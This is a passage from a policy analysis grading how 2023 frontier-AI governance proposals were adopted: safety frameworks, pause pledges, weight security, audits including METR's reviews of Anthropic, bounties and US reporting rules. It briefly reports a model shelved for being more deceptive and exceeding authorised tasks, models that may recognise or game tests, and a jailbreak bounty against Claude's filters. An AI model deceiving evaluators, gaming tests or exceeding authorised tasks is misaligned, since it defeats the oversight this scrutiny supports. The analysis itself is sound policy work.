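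Google DeepMind published its first policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024. It set "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. If a model approached one of these levels before suitable safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or release, or add other protections such as more precise tests. Much of the wording is tentative. Google was "aiming" to test at certain intervals and called its release safeguards illustrative. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the policy under the title *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

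All three companies measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase and OpenAI after any increase of more than twofold, while Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google also tested every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run.

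The length of the interval matters because a model can become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic and Google both wanted their warnings to go off when a model was at one-sixth of the danger level. Suppose danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, so the warning goes off at 10. A model tested at 9 units doesn't trigger it. Under Anthropic's rule, the next test comes at 36 units, well short of 60. Under Google's rule, it comes at 54, which leaves little room for error if researchers have misjudged where the danger begins.

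These intervals limit how far a model can advance before somebody tests it, but they don't limit the jump from one generation to the next. A company could train a model with 50 times the effective compute of its predecessor, as long as it stopped for tests along the way and nothing triggered a pause. No law or international commitment has included the limit that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, so its grade is "not taken up".

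Companies adopted the general idea of a policy for responding to dangerous results, and there is unusually good evidence of a connection to the 2023 papers. Eight of the ten Google DeepMind employees who co-wrote the evaluation paper appear in the acknowledgements of Google's framework. Three of them, Lewis Ho, Sebastian Farquhar and Allan Dafoe, developed the framework or led the work on it. Anthropic modelled its policy on an approach it credited to ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, another co-author of the evaluation paper.

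But Christiano and ARC Evals were already developing that approach. The papers and the first policies seem to have come from the same small group of people, and the companies might have written similar policies if neither paper had appeared. Anthropic, Google and the frontier regulation paper all use a three-month interval, but this is weak evidence of the paper's influence because many businesses review things quarterly.

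### From a British request to law

In September 2023, Britain's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas, including model testing, security and the prevention of misuse. The companies published them on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley Park summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

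On the same day, the UK government published its own guide to what such policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Under the first of its nine processes, "responsible capability scaling", companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause development or release if the safeguards were not ready. The thresholds would be specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed one. The government also suggested that companies warn customers they might lose access to a model. This resembled Shevlane and colleagues' earlier advice against firm promises.

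The government said that companies did not have to follow the guide and that it was not recommending any particular combination of practices. The guide shows that officials knew of these proposals, but they had collected ideas from companies, academics and research institutes, so it does not show which proposals came from the papers. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own.

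At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies turned much of this advice into a joint promise. They included Meta, xAI, Samsung, China's Zhipu.ai and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, as well as the three that already had policies. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

- assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
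- set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased weights;
- refrain from developing or releasing a model at all if it could not do so;
- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. More companies had signed by February 2025. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could make the same promise and stop at very different points. They also reserved the right to change their approaches, as long as they explained the changes publicly.

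California made part of this compulsory in January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and uses its assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or require the framework to provide for a pause. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The grade is therefore binding for having and following a policy, but voluntary for most of its contents.

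The EU code of practice goes further, requiring signatories to define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. They may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If not, they must first take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Of all the instruments, the code is closest to what the 2023 papers recommended, but signing is voluntary, and signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

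GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is convincing for the two state laws, which came later and require companies to publish similar documents, but less so for the EU Act. Negotiators agreed on that Act's main terms in December 2023, when only Anthropic had a detailed policy and OpenAI was about to publish one. The frameworks are more likely to have influenced the EU Act's code of practice.

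### OpenAI's rules and the four classes

OpenAI was still applying its original rules in February 2025, when it described how it was meeting its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). In April it replaced them with a version that has only two levels, High and Critical.

| Class in the frontier regulation paper | Closest level in OpenAI's 2025 framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Below High | Very little: neither scheme adds restrictions |
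| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | None | OpenAI has to decide whether to treat an uncertain case as High or Critical; the paper suggests a period of monitoring |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | High | Both allow release with safeguards, but OpenAI's framework leaves more of the choice of safeguards to the company |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | Critical | The paper rules out release; OpenAI can release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient |

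The last row differs because OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while the paper's fourth class also depends on whether safeguards would work. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards and security, but the company can then continue.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability Critical and released the model with safeguards. If those safeguards reliably prevent serious attacks, the model belongs in the paper's third class, and Anderljung and colleagues would also have allowed its release. Otherwise, it belongs in the fourth. The Zero Energy results can't settle which class is right, because the model was tested with its safeguards off.

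OpenAI's scheme also lacks the paper's second class, which matters when a company is unsure how to classify a model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was unsure whether it had reached Critical. Under the paper's scheme, that doubt would lead to a particular set of precautions and a time limit for reviewing them. OpenAI's scheme instead requires the company to treat the model as either Critical or below it. Treating it as Critical is safer but more expensive for OpenAI, which makes the decision.

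### Protecting the weights

Rules about release depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because anyone who steals the weights can ignore the rules. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to prepare for threats from employees and contractors, from outsiders such as foreign governments, and from the model itself. They suggested that developers attack their own infrastructure to find weaknesses, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and require two people to approve any change to the systems that run it.

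The first company policies adopted much of this in principle. For a level 3 model, Anthropic wanted security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Google described five levels of protection and compared four of them with a scale from RAND. The levels ranged from ordinary industry security to a system in which people would generally have no access to the weights and specialised hardware would protect the model while it ran. OpenAI promised to strengthen its security by the time a model reached high risk.

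The White House and Seoul promises also included protecting unreleased model weights. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, so weight security gets a grade of "binding" there. It gets "partial" in California, where SB 53 requires developers to describe their security and do what they describe, but sets no minimum standard.

Outsiders have found it hard to tell how well companies keep these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for model weight security was only 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero on it.

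A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, so some of the 11 may have had excellent security. The study is better evidence that the public could not check the promise than that companies had broken it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks that companies published after Seoul in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They compared 12 frameworks with 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. This is a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. It also measures the quality of a written plan. A company could score well and then ignore its plan, or score badly and act cautiously. (Outside checks on whether companies follow their plans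 belong with audits.)

### Pausing

Pausing development costs a company more than any of the other recommendations. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 93% agreed that leading AI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Stopping a training run while competitors continue theirs is harder than agreeing to a pause in a survey.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, a process for outside review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.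 Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quoted the company's explanation that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member defended the change as a move from a fixed trigger towards more flexible responses.

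Critics answer that a commitment is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes difficult. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. If Anthropic, which had promoted such commitments more than most, would not keep this one, other companies had little reason to make their own.

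The text of the 2023 policy supports the critics on one point. Ordinary commercial rivalry was foreseeable, and Anthropic had already considered competition when it made its promise. It would loosen its rules in response to competition only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable to release one of its own, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom".

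Its argument about a lone pause may still be right. Stopping achieves little if a less careful competitor builds the same model a few months later, and a company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others behave. But every leading developer can use this argument, and each has a financial interest in believing it. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to say so publicly and to remain more cautious than that competitor.

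If the argument is correct, governments have a reason to impose the same rule on everybody. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, which fits Anderljung and colleagues' doubts about self-regulation.

Anthropic's own pledge gets the grade "reversed." Anthropic and other companies also promised in Seoul not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and that promise remains in place on paper. Anthropic has also signed the EU code, which commits it to proceed only when risks are acceptable. It is hard to see how a company could keep either promise in every case without being willing to pause alone.

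Companies have since held back models when no rule clearly required it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

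OpenAI did not release the model after it got a bad result on alignment evaluations, which is close to what Shevlane and colleagues had recommended. The decision hurt OpenAI commercially, so it is better evidence of restraint than a written policy. But OpenAI kept developing more capable models and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Shevlane and colleagues' warning about selection applies here, because a successor that does better on the same tests may be safer or may only be better at passing them.

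Anthropic moved closer to a training pause that same month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage in which Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

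Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore closer to the frontier regulation paper's suggestion that developers reach safety and security milestones before training begins than to the evaluation paper's advice to stop after a bad result. Nine months before the decision, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. The company was still willing to slow down, but it alone decided when and for how long.

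Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a median forecast in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' training runs continued during the delay. Six weeks may still be enough to fix a particular weakness in Anthropic's security, so the delay could make its next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

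## Independent audits and access for outside researchers

AI companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed their own safety policies. Three of the four papers recommended that outsiders check. The mildest proposal was the task force on auditing that Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020, and the strongest was the call for compulsory audits in the evaluation paper of May 2023. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues took a middle position, asking that outside experts have enough access, time and money to examine frontier models properly.

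### How an audit differs from an invited test

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished external audits from two other kinds of model evaluation. A developer's own staff test the model, and nobody can replace them because they know its design best and have the most access. Outside researchers study whatever interests them about the model, usually through an API (an interface that lets their software send requests to it). An auditor has the narrower job of helping decide whether the developer can safely release this model or train the next one. Shevlane and colleagues thought that in a mature system, a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before starting a risky training run.

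Most outside evaluation of frontier models has been closer to an invited test than an audit. For example, a company might give a biosecurity group access to an early version of a model for a week and summarise the findings in its system card. The company picks the group, the question, the version and the deadline, and its contract may let it withhold the results. An auditor would check a claim the company makes, such as that it ran every test in its safety policy before release. The auditor would need test logs, internal documents and interviews with the people who approved the release, because prompting the model can't show whether the company ran the tests.

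### What governments required

Order 14110 told NIST to start work on guidance for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", but it did not require private developers to be audited. That instruction is closer to the 2020 request for research than to anything in the 2023 papers. In March 2024 another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended that the government write guidelines for AI auditors and require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed. The agency had no power to impose this on developers.

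The commitments companies made at the summits were voluntary. At Bletchley, companies agreed to let governments test their models. At Seoul, they promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

In the EU, the European Parliament had wanted independent experts to help assess foundation models, but the final AI Act doesn't say that anyone outside the company must take part in evaluating a model. The code of practice filled some of this gap. Its signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

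- The model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as another model that has already been through the full assessment.
- The company searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is easy to use because evaluators are scarce. The code also calls only for evaluations of models, while the evaluation paper proposed that auditors examine developers' own risk assessments too. The Commission may appoint independent experts when it evaluates a model itself, but it doesn't have to. The EU could have written a stricter rule, because its Digital Services Act already makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year. The EU's grade is "partial".

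American state legislators proposed compulsory audits three times, but none of these requirements became law. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025.

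SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved before a release. A developer can comply by truthfully reporting that outside evaluators had a very small role, so audits are graded "not taken up" in both states. The bills show that legislators considered the idea, so ignorance of the papers' advice doesn't explain the outcome.

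### "Frontier AI Auditing"

In January 2026, nearly six years after the 2020 report he led, Miles Brundage was still trying to get an auditing system built. He had left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) did much of the work that the 2020 task force was supposed to do. Seven of its 48 authors, including Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, had also co-written the 2020 report, so the new paper is not independent support for the old one.

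The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor looks at the whole company, including its computing hardware, security, decision-making and the models that only its employees use, all of which a test of one public model could miss.

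Brundage and colleagues concluded that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Most third-party assessments use only public information and products. When a developer gives evaluators more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can heavily influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Outsiders may not know the conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

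To show how much confidence an audit deserves, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it provides | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly conclusions about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company supplies | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a broader view of company risks | Yes; a near-term goal for the leading developers |
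| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier developers. An audit at that level can be useful, but it might not catch a company determined to mislead the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues say four things are missing: high standards for audits, enough auditors, incentives for companies to use them, and the technology for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Their proposed remedies include accreditation for auditors, audit requirements in government purchasing, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. They also want audit findings to expire, because a company can change its model or the software around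 it within days of an audit.

The 2026 proposals are much more detailed than those of May 2023 but rely less on direct compulsion. They do not include a general law requiring every frontier developer to be audited. Instead, purchasing rules would affect companies that want government contracts, and insurers could demand audits before covering AI risks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented attempts at this kind of scrutiny are by METR, the non-profit that was called ARC Evals when it worked with the British taskforce. Its web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026. Companies cooperated on 12 of them. METR did the other three, all on Chinese models that anyone could download, without the developers. It has also reviewed companies' own risk assessments, which is closer to auditing.

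Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, was one such assessment. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered. It acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. The section includes a review of this argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

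METR gave its opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Beth Barnes had co-written the 2020 report that asked for research on auditing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept their conclusions.

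Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, but for a different reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that gets weaker as models become more capable. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

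The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. But they could not check whether Anthropic's account was complete, because they had no way to look for incidents that the company had missed or left out. They were also not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk. On the scale in "Frontier AI Auditing", their review is AAL-1 at most.

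Anthropic had given METR somewhat more information in earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. For its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR then prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

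Five days before the October review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get "employee-like access", much deeper than the reviewers had had, and that METR would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture.

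The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A companion report concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

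Readers could not check much of the reasoning behind that second finding. According to the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Although the reviewers saw far more in November than the little they had seen in October, the public had to take more of the November review on trust because it was redacted, whereas the reviewers had published everything they wrote in October.

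Other companies have begun to follow. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on the risks of AI agents inside companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

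OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories promised to work with external "auditors or evaluators". A company can keep that promise by working only with evaluators, without anyone auditing it. The grade for outside scrutiny of the leading developers is "voluntary". Access has improved a great deal since 2023, but the companies can still withdraw it.

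### Objections to audits

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it, and the company can shop around for an auditor who will. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies provide free access and computing credits that it uses in its research. METR still depends on these companies, since one that disliked a report could end METR's access.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted people from AI labs. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw because of such ties. METR also had too few staff. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic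 could revoke any authority METR had.

The best evidence in METR's defence is that it publicly said one Anthropic report had not supported its conclusion and another was far from adequate. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to write that. But later evaluators may not behave as well as the first ones, particularly if auditing becomes a profitable business. "Frontier AI Auditing" recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on their clients. Three of the paper's authors work for METR, so METR is not an outside voice on these safeguards.

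Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" might be premature. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with agreed accounting rules. AI companies don't make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra also thought that standards could not develop if everyone had to rely on opaque judgements.

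This objection is convincing for the hardest question, whether a model is safe, but much weaker for simpler ones. An auditor does not need a theory of misalignment to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, used the model version it named, or reported every result, so those checks could start now. However, a clean audit of this kind would not show whether the tests were any good, and the public might easily take it to mean that the model is safe.

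Bad standards can also make audits a formality. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether it covered their tools. A duty to audit frontier models would be easier to enforce if it applied to a short list of named developers.

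Companies also object that audits expose secrets. This concern is partly legitimate, because a detailed account of how to bypass a safeguard would help attackers, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Auditors can inspect such material on company premises and give the full report only to the board and, in some cases, regulators. The published version would then have to indicate what is missing, as METR's did. The auditor's independence matters more when evidence is redacted, because the public can't check that evidence and has to trust the auditor.

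Cost is the weakest objection to compulsory audits of the largest developers. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a few specialists, and California's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt small developers. Qualified people are scarcer than money, and if each leading developer needed a team of six for months at a time, the existing non-profits would soon run out of staff. Compulsory audits could then delay releases for reasons unrelated to safety, or push companies to hire auditors with little experience of AI.

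### Bounties for bias and safety flaws

Bounties are a cheaper way to get outside help. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, and in 2020 Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to try the same for reports of bias and safety problems.

Twitter ran an early contest of this kind in the summer of 2021. It published the code of its photo-cropping algorithm and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for showing how it could cause harm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the algorithm tended to favour people who looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. The contest produced a clear finding for little money, but it didn't become a lasting programme. Twitter dismissed most of the team behind it in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

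When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in April 2023, it at first paid for ordinary security flaws but not for problems with model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such problems often can't be fixed one at a time like software bugs. In July 2023, the White House commitments included "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for finding weaknesses in AI systems.

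Anthropic has published some of the most useful results. It invited people to attack new filters designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten of its forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found one. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack an improved version for a week, this time with eight questions. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

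The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic had changed the filters to make them less likely to refuse harmless questions. Even so, a company that stopped after the closed test might have been overconfident.

Bounties are graded "voluntary." Safety bounties have fared better than bias bounties, probably because it is easier to agree on whether a jailbreak works than on whether an output is biased. The company chooses what counts as a flaw, so a researcher who finds a problem outside its rules gets no money and may not get legal protection.

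### Access and legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a model without the company's invitation may have to break its terms of service, for example by trying to make the model produce dangerous or abusive text. The company can then close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

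The counter-argument is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A company often can't tell from a few prompts whether somebody wants to study a weapon or build one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer an independent appeal to anyone whose account they closed. "Frontier AI Auditing" supports a narrower safe harbour for researchers and auditors who follow established practices.

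American law protects some of this work. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear whether it applies to research on bias or harmful advice, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for research on the trustworthiness of AI, partly because it thought many of the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms of service.

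The EU code goes furthest. Its signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing findings. This protection covers only evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The grade is partial because researchers must qualify for access and companies can choose not to sign.

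Outside the code, researchers get access mostly through small grants. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give selected researchers around $1,000 of API credit. This can pay for a modest study of how a public model answers questions, but a long experiment with AI agents could use it up in a day. The credit also doesn't let researchers examine the model's weights or test an unreleased version.

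## Reporting to governments, sharing incidents and protecting whistleblowers

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to learn about frontier models while companies were still planning and training them, whereas outside researchers mostly study models after release. A regulator who doesn't know what companies are building may write rules for the wrong firms or choose measures that don't work. In 2023, most of the available information about AI models came from non-governmental groups, which could not force companies to answer their questions.

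The frontier regulation paper suggested that governments could set up a framework for voluntary disclosure or require regular reports, as the United States has done with listed companies since 1934. It also suggested that they could protect employees who give safety-critical information to the authorities and make companies report accidents above a certain severity.

These reports would be worth stealing because they would describe unreleased models and the defences protecting them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed, set rules for how long to keep it, and show it to few people.

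In the verifiable-claims report of 2020, Brundage and colleagues made the narrower request that developers share more information about incidents, meaning unexpected or unwanted AI behaviour that caused harm or could have done so. The evaluation paper of May 2023 extended this to test results. It proposed that developers tell other developers, outside experts or regulators when a model did something alarming in a test, even if nobody had been hurt. Governments could set up a formal process for such reports and keep a list of high-risk or banned training methods, adding to it when a report was worrying enough. None of the laws and orders compared here provides for such a list, so the list is graded "not taken up".

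### The American reporting duty and its end

The US government came closest to the frontier regulation paper's proposal in section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110. President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the largest models or intended to. They had to cover:

- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack;
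- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. It lets the government demand information from companies to study whether an industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department had already used this power to survey other industries.

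The department explained in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that military suppliers were building AI into aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software. The government therefore needed to know which models would be available, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. It also had to prepare for enemies using such models, which is why the department asked about tests involving biological weapons.

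The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and history. It argued that collecting information about AI models had little to do with the Act's traditional aims, such as boosting production and stockpiling goods. The department had a good answer to the argument about the text, because the Act expressly allows it to gather information for industry studies. The objection is stronger against the long-term plan. A single survey of who trains large models is easy to describe as an industry study, but indefinite reporting on safety tests looks more like regulation. President Trump revoked the order before a court had to decide whether the Act allowed it.

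The order gave the department 90 days to start. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford University event, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

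In September 2024, the department proposed to replace this single survey with a permanent routine:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the department about any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months.
2. The department would reply with questions about the subjects listed in the order.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven more days for each set of follow-up questions.
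4. A company with no further large training runs would confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop.

For example, under the proposed rule, a company planning to start training in early October would have had to report this by 15 April. Officials could then have had detailed answers months before training began, but the rule would have given them no power to stop the training if they disliked the answers.

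The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters, and that the survey would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one person. Even several times that would be a small expense for a company that could afford a training run of this size.

The department accepted comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarises a copy collected in mid-November, which was still a proposal. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began. The grade is "reversed".

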